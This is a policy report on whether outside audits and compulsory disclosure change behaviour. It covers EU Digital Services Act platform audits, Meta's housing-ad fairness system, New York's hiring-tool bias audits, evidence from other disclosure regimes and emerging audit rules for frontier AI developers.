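The DSA requires more of companies after an audit finds a problem. A platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report, and the next year's audit covers the same duties.

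This process has led to some repairs. YouTube, for example, agreed to add a missing advertising label to its mobile app. The process also leaves a record of refusals, so a regulator can see which problems a company knew about and chose not to fix. But readers who learned of a fault from the November 2024 reports had to wait until November 2025 for another auditor's view of whether the company had fixed it. If the second auditor gave no opinion on that duty, as happened with X's management of systemic risk, they had to wait longer.

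A refusal, such as X's of its first auditor's advice on risk, brings no penalty unless the Commission builds its own case.

### Did audits lead to the Commission's fines?

The Commission fined three companies under the DSA between December 2025 and July 2026. All three investigations began before the company's first audit was complete, so the audits can't have prompted them.

| Company | Investigation opened | Fine | Breach |
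|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading checkmarks, a poor advertising archive, obstacles to researchers' access |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate assessment and reduction of systemic risks |

X appears to have used its audit as evidence in its own defence. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, had judged its advertising archive largely compliant. In replying to X's arguments about the archive, the European Commission (2026) included a section on a claim about the independent audit's conclusions. This suggests that X cited the favourable conclusion, but the Commission found a breach anyway. The fine also covered the blue checkmark, which exposed users to scams and impersonation, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X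 €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

A regulator that overrules a lenient audit makes the system safer, because a company can't protect itself by finding a friendly auditor. But the Commission also had to redo the auditor's work.

The case against Temu relied on mystery shopping, a kind of test that platform auditors have seldom used. Regulators commissioned an independent testing organisation to buy products from Temu as an ordinary customer would. The Commission concluded that EU consumers were very likely to come across illegal items there, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). An auditor who reviewed only Temu's procedures for assessing risk could not have measured how many illegal products got through.

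AliExpress received the largest fine for failing at the two duties that auditors have found hardest to judge. In the first round of audits, only X's auditor reached negative conclusions on these duties. AliExpress's auditor had therefore either accepted the company's work, perhaps with comments, or given no conclusion, in a period when the Commission considered AliExpress to be breaking the law. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) notes that the infringements lasted until at least June 2025.

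It is hard to establish how much the Commission uses audits internally, because it generally keeps the evidence from its investigations confidential. The X decision became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). Officials may read every audit and use the weak points to decide what to ask next. If they do, they could say so in their decisions without revealing anything sensitive, because the audits are already public.

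The cases also continue after the fines. Temu had until 28 August 2026 to propose how it would correct its risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Board for Digital Services then had a month to give an opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide. AliExpress's plan was due on 20 October, so on the same timetable the Commission might not decide on it until 20 December, 33 months after opening the case. X has appealed against its fine, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, and AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal too.

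### Meta's housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook choose who is allowed to see an ad, but Meta's algorithm decides which of those people see it. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that this second step discriminated in housing ads by race, sex and other characteristics, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled within a week. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. The penalty was tiny for Meta, but the settlement also required it to change the algorithm.

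Meta built a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. "Variance" here has a special meaning:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's actual views|

Each group's share of the eligible audience is weighted by how many ads its members saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. Suppose the eligible audience is 30% Black, 20% Hispanic, 40% white and 10% other, but the ad's views are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other. The variance is 10%, because 10% of the views would have to move from white users to Black users to match the eligible audience.

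While an ad is running, the system measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers the amount Meta bids to show it to particular users. Users report their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas.

The settlement set the percentage of housing ads that had to have a variance below 10% and below 5%, with stricter targets for ads with over 1,000 views. The table compares the final targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

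| Share of housing ads with | Target, 300+ views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

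Guidehouse, a consultancy, was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid it, and the Justice Department had to consent. The Justice Department required Meta to provide any information necessary to check the targets, and a court would settle disputes about access. Every four months, Meta reported its results and Guidehouse recalculated them.

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly on all eight targets, but Meta had supplied the totals for each ad that Guidehouse used. If Meta had miscounted the views, both would have reached the same wrong answer. Guidehouse also created artificial data to test Meta's method and looked for ways that sampling, privacy protections and missing information could inflate the results. It concluded that the problems it found in Meta's reported data, even together, could not have closed the gap between the results and the targets.

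### An independent test of Meta's system

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. None of the ads was really about housing, because Meta can reject a housing ad that lacks the label. The products and services advertised included a hair product, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 views.

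The researchers ran 36 pairs, 18 to study race and 18 to study sex. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

This is good evidence that the system changed who saw the ads, but weaker evidence of how close their audiences came to Meta's real benchmark. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that had the system switched on. This made those ads likely to look close to the benchmark. But a flawed estimate would not explain why switching the system on moved the audiences so consistently.

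The system also had side effects. On average, ads reached 9.82% fewer people with it on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%.

The clearest losses involved the hair product, which Meta's algorithm had shown disproportionately to Black women. In four of six tests, switching the system on reduced the number of people in both groups who saw the ad. Researchers call this levelling down, since it makes the groups more equal without helping either. An ad for a flat would be shown in a less discriminatory way, but fewer people of any race might see it.

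The targets would not have discouraged this. They count views instead of people, so an algorithm could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the result would count as perfectly equal. They also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% received 78.9% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, but they recommend that the reviewer check. Guidehouse received no information on costs, so it could not have noticed that the ads had become more expensive.

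The researchers tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 budgets, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and at lower cost. The losses therefore came from Meta's design and were not necessary for fairness.

### Did the outside review make the difference?

Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets for Guidehouse to verify. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under the housing, job and credit labels. Black users received 60–65% of the views without the system and 43–44% with the housing label, but still 55–60% with the job or credit label. Variance stayed above 10% with the job and credit labels.

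The company said it used the same system for housing ads and the other ads, but the system worked much better for housing ads, where a court could enforce numerical targets. This comparison used one ad and three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It also can't separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the reviewer, because housing ads had both and the other ads had neither.

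The change probably came from earlier research and government action rather than from the reviewer. Journalists and academics had documented biased ad delivery for years, the housing department investigated, and the Justice Department went to court. Guidehouse arrived after Meta had agreed to build the system, and its job was to make it harder for Meta to claim success without achieving it. The settlement gave Guidehouse a definition of success that both sides had accepted. New York's auditors report a number but have no target to compare it with, and the DSA's auditors usually have to judge whether a company met a duty that isn't defined by a number.

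The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse. Anyone could repeat the paired ads for $40 a pair to see whether the system still works as well.

### When the auditor is a public body

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines the Dutch central government and reports to parliament. It has a legal right to the records it needs, and the bodies it audits cannot choose or dismiss it. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it tested nine systems against a framework it had published the year before, which covers governance, data and models, privacy and IT security.

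Three of the nine algorithms the Court audited met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for example, used a system to predict where and when crime was likely, but had not checked it for bias. The office responsible for identity data relied on outside software to judge the quality of passport photographs and couldn't determine for itself whether those judgments were correct. The Court named the organisations and described the faults.

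The Netherlands Court of Audit can't fine anyone or order a system switched off. It makes recommendations, ministers respond, and parliament can press them. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the Dutch data protection authority began coordinating algorithm oversight in 2023. The audit added to the pressure for such measures, but the main cause was a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The Dutch cabinet had resigned over it in January 2021.

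The Court returned to the subject in 2024 and counted 433 AI systems in central government. Only about 5% were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The survey covered different systems, so it can't show whether the six failing algorithms improved. But it suggests other departments had not learned much from those failures, even though the auditor was independent and its findings were public.

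### Has Local Law 144 reduced discrimination?

Nobody knows what happens after an audit finds a problem, and the published audits can't be used to find out. A before-and-after study needs a baseline from before the law, but most of the audits exist because of the law. The first ones date from around the time enforcement began, when vendors might already have corrected their tools.

Comparing the audits from 2023 and 2024 doesn't show whether employers fixed the problems. Gerchick and colleagues found later reports for only 13 of 25 audits. If employers dropped their worst tools or stopped publishing their worst results, the remaining ratios would be higher on average in either case. A ratio can also change because the employer hired for different jobs, the auditor pooled data from other companies, or more applicants disclosed their race.

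A fair test would need records for individual applicants, from at least a year before the law took effect to several years after. For each applicant, a researcher would want to know:

- the job, its location and the date of the application;
- the applicant's race and sex, and some measure of qualifications;
- the score, the version of the tool and the weight the employer gave it;
- who got an interview and who got the job.

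The same employers' jobs in other cities could serve as a comparison. Suppose the impact ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for jobs in New York and from 0.75 to 0.80 for similar jobs in Chicago. New York would presumably have seen the same rise of 0.05 without the law, so the law's effect would be 0.03.

This method could miss the effect of New York's law if a vendor improves its tool in response and supplies the improved version to customers everywhere. The ratios would then rise equally in both cities, and the law would seem to have done nothing even though its effect had spread beyond New York. Researchers could partly deal with this by also comparing vendors that had many New York customers with vendors that had few.

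The study would also need to be large. Suppose a tool selects 38% of a group's applicants before the law and 40% after. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 9,300 applicants from the group in each period. Few employers have that many, but a vendor does. The pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues used end just before the law took effect, so they could serve as the baseline for one vendor's tool if the company released later records.

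Studying scores and interviews would still answer only part of the question. If employers abandoned their tools because of the law, researchers would need to compare the tools with the recruiters who replaced them. If an employer instead gave the score less weight to avoid the audit, its hiring would also change, for better or worse, but the employer would publish nothing.

The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, Local Law 25 of 2026, requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. People rejected by a hiring tool never become employees of that company, so the study will need to include applicants to measure discrimination in hiring. The department could also request applicant records whenever it investigates an employer under Local Law 144, and collect the same records again a year later.

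## When does compulsory disclosure change behaviour?

Compulsory disclosure changes behaviour when the discloser needs to please someone who uses the information, or when compiling it makes the discloser pay more attention to its own performance. Studies of mine safety and pay gaps found improvements of just over 10%, and studies of drinking water found improvements of about a third or more. The most famous success, restaurant hygiene grades, now looks much weaker than it did, and report cards on heart surgery seem to have harmed patients. A job seeker can do very little with a New York bias audit. The EU's platform audits have more capable readers, including one that can impose fines.

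### How disclosure is supposed to work

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe disclosure as a cycle. A government makes an organisation publish information. Users notice it, work out what it means for them and change what they do. The organisation then notices the change, interprets it and responds. This account draws on American disclosure systems covering subjects from company accounts to restaurant hygiene.

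Users are likely to act only if the information helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they make the decision, and makes sense to them. The discloser then has to care about their response and be able to act on it. A car maker that loses sales over a poor safety rating may need three or four years to redesign the car.

American employers, for example, must label hazardous substances in the workplace. The labels have had little impact, partly because workers who learned of a danger had few other jobs to choose from and little power to change their conditions.

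People can also respond in ways that defeat the law's purpose. Shoppers might use nutrition labels to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. Fung and colleagues would say that the labels had an effect but were not effective, because they were meant to reduce heart disease and other chronic illnesses.

Disclosure can work when people other than those the law is meant to protect use the information. A 1975 American law, strengthened in 1989, makes banks disclose their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate better lending. Regulators could also consider the figures when a bank wanted approval for a merger. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective and cite research linking it to better access to mortgages for minorities in the 1990s. Like New York's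 bias audits, the system made outcomes by race public, but advocacy groups could also press a bank when it needed a regulator's approval.

### What the critics dispute

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and many other subjects, and concluded that disclosure laws usually fail. For such a law to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to provide it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think all this rarely happens, mainly because most people dislike complicated decisions and try to avoid them.

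Each new disclosure also competes with all the others. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes an American mortgage form that a government agency carefully simplified. The form did well in tests, but a borrower completing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by burdening small companies with fixed costs or taking the place of better regulation.

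Both sides agree that compulsory disclosure often fails. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed 18 disclosure policies and found that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". They think better design can fix many of them, while Ben-Shahar thinks little would be lost by abandoning compulsory disclosure.

Fung and colleagues want intermediaries, such as journalists and consumer groups, to turn difficult data into something people can use. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that these groups need compulsory disclosure, because the groups can test products themselves. That argument works well for products anyone can buy and test, such as toasters, but poorly for hiring tools, because only the employer and the vendor have records of the people the tool rejected.

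In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb (2015) argues that their criticism applies mainly to disclosures meant to help people reason carefully about a choice. Other disclosures work by drawing attention to something. When Starbucks had to post calorie counts, customers bought 6% fewer calories per transaction, although a survey found no significant improvement in their knowledge of the counts. Bubb would judge each disclosure on the evidence instead of presuming that disclosure works or fails.

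Disclosure can also work without influencing customers. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts points out that having to report a figure may prompt a company to review its conduct, and that published accounts help investors sue and regulators enforce the law. Disclosure can therefore work through at least four channels: choices by users, pressure from investors or the press, legal action, and the company's attention to its own figures.

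### Customers: restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, after a television report showed filthy restaurant kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants grade cards based on their hygiene inspections. Many restaurants had to display the card in the window, but in some cities display was voluntary. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change, using a main sample of 13,544 restaurants.

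One study found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards were introduced. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the illness result was cited in 61% of the policy debates it identified, and that the result was probably wrong.

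The basic comparison behind it was:

effect of grades = change in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California

This comparison works only if illness would have followed the same trend in both places without the grades. But Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began. Admissions across the region were already falling steeply. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties and found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its restaurant grading.

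In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) acknowledged that the drop in Los Angeles was significant only in comparison with central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might also have reduced illness in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that grade cards in restaurant windows could hardly have had an equal and immediate effect across 55,000 square miles. A much more convincing explanation for the drop is that the outbreak seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch, and egg producers had adopted stricter safety measures.

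Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue or inspection scores, so customers may well have responded to the grades. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out more lenient inspections, and without that evidence it is hard to know whether kitchens became cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, but either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors could explain the increase.

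### Investors: mine safety

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law offers a test of what happens when known information reaches investors.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report to the SEC. Safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11% relative to the other mines. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version of the study that covered 151 SEC-registered owners and found that injuries fell by 13%. Productivity also fell, which suggests the companies made real and costly changes.

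Investors seem to have noticed the disclosures. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost an average of 0.39% of its value when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to clear people from a dangerous part of a mine. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $3.9 million.

The law's effect is difficult to isolate because large mining companies were under other pressure to improve after an explosion killed 29 miners at a listed company's mine in April 2010. But the share price reactions make it plausible that pressure from investors played a part. The companies also disclosed specific findings by government inspectors, which investors could interpret without knowing much about mining.

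### The discloser's own attention: water and pay

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their total violations by 30–44% and their more serious health violations by 40–57%.

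Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the analysis to more than 46,000 suppliers across the country. The required method of disclosure depended on the number of people served:

| People served | How the supplier had to share the report |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide it on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
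| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online |

The researchers matched similar suppliers on either side of each threshold and compared their violations before and after the law. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the improvement lasted at least four years. But they found no robust evidence that mailing the report or posting it online reduced violations further. The customers' income, race and politics didn't seem to matter either.

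This makes pressure from customers an unlikely explanation. Customers can't usually switch to another water supplier, and a mailed report should have provoked more complaints than a notice in a newspaper. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that suppliers learned from preparing the reports and improved their processes, although they had no direct evidence of this.

Two of the three, Bennear and Olmstead, had earlier considered that explanation unlikely. In a commentary on the Massachusetts study, they pointed out that suppliers already had to measure violations and report them to the state, so suppliers learned nothing from the new reports. The objection is serious, but a manager may pay more attention to a figure that is about to go to the public than to one that a technician sends to a state office. If so, expecting the public to read the report can influence managers even if hardly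 anyone reads it.

Some suppliers may also have improved their figures without improving their water. Earlier research had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. They did check whether suppliers had used more disinfectant to kill microbes, which would create more potentially carcinogenic by-products, and found no evidence of it.

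Pay-gap reporting is closer to a bias audit, because it also compares groups without setting a pass mark. A 2006 Danish law requires many firms with at least 35 employees to report pay statistics by sex to their staff. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues compared firms above and below the size threshold in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022). They found that the law reduced the pay gap by about 13%, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

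So a company may respond to a disclosed number even when no law sets a target for it. But the readers in Denmark were employees. They could complain, bargain or leave, and their managers had to keep working with them. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, may never contact the employer again. The Danish result also shows that a gap can narrow without much benefit to the group that was behind.

### When disclosure does harm

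In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on deaths after heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) used national data on older patients at risk of needing heart surgery, not only those whom surgeons chose to operate on.

The report cards matched patients with hospitals better, as intended, but doctors and hospitals also began selecting their patients. According to a University of Bristol summary, severely ill patients got fewer bypass operations and more of the less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

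For example, a hospital might have 100 patients. For 90, surgery carries a 1% risk of death. The other 10 are severely ill, and their risk of death is 20% with surgery and 30% without it.

| | Surgeons operate on everyone | Surgeons refuse the ten sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported death rate after surgery | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The hospital looks almost three times as safe, but one more patient is likely to die. Report cards can adjust for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may know things about a patient that the formula leaves out.

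An employer could improve its impact ratio in a similar way. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.7. The employer might then recruit less at colleges whose female graduates tend to score low. If 20 fewer women apply, all of whom the tool would have rejected, it still selects 35 women, but out of 80, and the ratio rises to 0.875. There is no evidence that employers do this, but a regulator could look for it by comparing the number of applicants in each group from year to year.

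### What can a job seeker do with a bias audit?

A job seeker first has to find the audit. An employer can give notice of its tool in the job advertisement, by post or email, or on its website, and the notice doesn't have to include the audit results. The Cornell students in *Null Compliance* spent up to half an hour on each employer, so someone applying for 30 jobs might need 15 hours to search as carefully.

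The table is also hard to use, even for someone who understands impact ratios. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.7, while another's advances 10% of each, a ratio of 1.0. A Black applicant who chose by the ratio would pick the second employer, where Black applicants advance much less often. The published selection rates would show this, although they also depend on who applied. Scoring rates, which are measured at the median, help even less.

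Finally, the applicant needs a useful choice. The city's rule requires the notice to explain how to request an alternative selection process, but does not require the employer to offer one, so the applicant may have to accept the tool or give up on the job. If many Black applicants avoid an employer because its ratio for them is low, the employer may end up hiring fewer Black people without changing its tool.

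Better design could help with the first two problems. The city could require employers to put the main results in the job advertisement, and job sites could show them in a standard format. A right to an alternative process would do more, because applicants could act on the information without giving up the job. It would also burden employers if many applicants distrusted their tools. But the alternative might be a recruiter who is just as biased.

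Other employers can probably make better use of these audits than applicants can. A company choosing between two hiring tools has staff who can study the results, a legal reason to care about them and a contract that vendors want. Such buyers could put pressure on vendors, but they would need audits that use comparable data and methods, which New York's often don't.

Lawsuits could also put pressure on employers, although employers who fear being sued have a reason to withhold a bad audit. Investors are less likely to react, because a low ratio for one hiring tool is weak evidence about a large company's profits. A newspaper could embarrass an employer by reporting a bad result, but it would have the same trouble comparing audits as buyers do.

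The most realistic way for disclosure to change behaviour may be by drawing employers' attention to their own results. Water suppliers already had their figures, but an employer might calculate its impact ratios for the first time because of the audit. A manager who learns that a tool rejects Black applicants far more often than others could change it before anyone complains. This won't happen if the employer relies on other companies' data, because it learns little about its own hiring. Some managers may prefer not to know, since the figures could later help someone sue them.

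Advocacy groups could use the published results more effectively if New York gave them bargaining power, as the mortgage law did. The city could, for example, consider employers' audit results when it awards contracts. It would have to look at more than the ratio, or employers would have another reason to manipulate their applicant pools.

### Who can use a DSA audit?

Very few ordinary users will read a DSA audit, but this matters less than in New York. The main readers are regulators, researchers and journalists, who have the time and often the skill to study long reports. Researchers can test a platform's claims and send the results to the European Commission, which has the power to act on them.

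This channel resembles the mortgage case, where specialists read the data and a regulator controlled something the banks wanted. It is probably the strongest channel for DSA audits, but it depends on the Commission using the audits, and there is little public evidence so far that the Commission does. Officials could strengthen it by asking platforms about specific negative findings soon after the reports arrive.

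Users have little power by comparison. Someone unhappy with a platform's audit can leave, but their friends, customers or favourite creators may stay. Advertisers have more influence because each can move a large budget elsewhere. To use audits this way, they would need findings that are comparable across platforms and cover the harms they care about, such as their ads appearing beside illegal content.

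Investors can't learn much from the overall audit opinion, because most platforms get a negative one. The mining evidence suggests investors respond better to specific and serious findings. EU law could require listed companies to include negative conclusions and rejected recommendations in their financial reports. Even then, most investors would probably care only if they expected the findings to lead to fines or lost business.

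Private lawsuits look less promising. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, and an audit might help them show that a breach occurred. But it would be hard for one person to prove that they lost money or became ill because a platform managed a systemic risk badly.

The audits may also make platforms examine their own conduct more closely, especially duties their managers had neglected. The large fall in negative conclusions about whether platforms explain why they delete posts fits this, although fear of the Commission could also explain it. Platforms probably learn less about their recommender systems, which they already measure constantly to increase engagement. An auditor would tell managers something new only by measuring what the company doesn't, such as how often the system shows self-harm videos to teenagers.

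## What follows for audits of frontier AI models?

No law in the United States or the EU yet requires frontier model developers to have an outsider audit how they manage catastrophic risk. Illinois will be the first to require this, from January 2028. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but they can choose the auditors and write the standards themselves, and they face no stated penalty for breaking the promise. Few companies train frontier models, so outsiders can easily tell which ones should be audited. Auditor independence, audit criteria and the secrecy of findings will probably be bigger problems than they are under the DSA.

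### Which rules require an audit?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither law requires them to hire an auditor. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the audit requirement in Illinois has "no analog in California or New York law".

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce systemic risks, but lets the providers do the testing themselves. Developers that sign a code of practice published in 2025 also promise to have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

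An audit covers more than an evaluation of this kind. An evaluator might measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. An auditor would also ask whether the company ran the tests it had promised and what it did about the results.

| Rule | Must an outsider examine the developer or its models? | Who picks the outsider? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | No | – | Yes |
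| EU AI Act | No, the provider evaluates its own model | – | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | No, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Yes |
| White House accord | Yes | The company | No |

OpenAI will also need a DSA audit of ChatGPT. That audit will concern the service's effects on European users, so it may not cover a model that OpenAI uses only inside the company.

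### What the Illinois auditor will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so avoiding all three would be costly for a large developer. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the California and New York laws, but warn of a growing patchwork of state rules.

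The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might contribute to such harm by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

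From 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous and what precautions it then takes. It must also cover how the developer manages the risk of using its models internally and how it prevents theft of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Once a year, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and the law's disclosure rules, and assesses its internal controls.

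The law does not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without finding out whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy programme had much the same weakness.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

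- the company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set the standards. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of AI systems and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord is only a page long, so readers can easily check the omission. None of the four layers involves publishing the auditor's findings.

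A company that ignores the voluntary AI accord faces no stated consequences, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

In early December, the companies agreed to each hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They may therefore hire auditors a month before they settle the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire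 auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and still receive no report for years.

The accord could still have some effect. A director will find a written warning about a serious fault harder to ignore than a rumour, and may later have to explain to shareholders or a court what they did about it. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

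### Who would need an audit?

Outsiders know who trains frontier models, but they can't see how much weight an employer gives to a hiring score. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement every year and will publish a list of those that have filed. Under the DSA, the Commission itself names the companies covered, whereas in Illinois a developer that failed to file would just be missing from the list. With so few candidates, a journalist would probably notice. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

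The audit thresholds could exempt dangerous models. A developer needs an audit only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million that trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish some basic information about the model but would not need an audit, however dangerous the model was. A company that built an equally capable model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ calculations would not be covered at all. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed computing threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Lawmakers could lower it, but that would also bring in harmless models.

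### What counts as passing?

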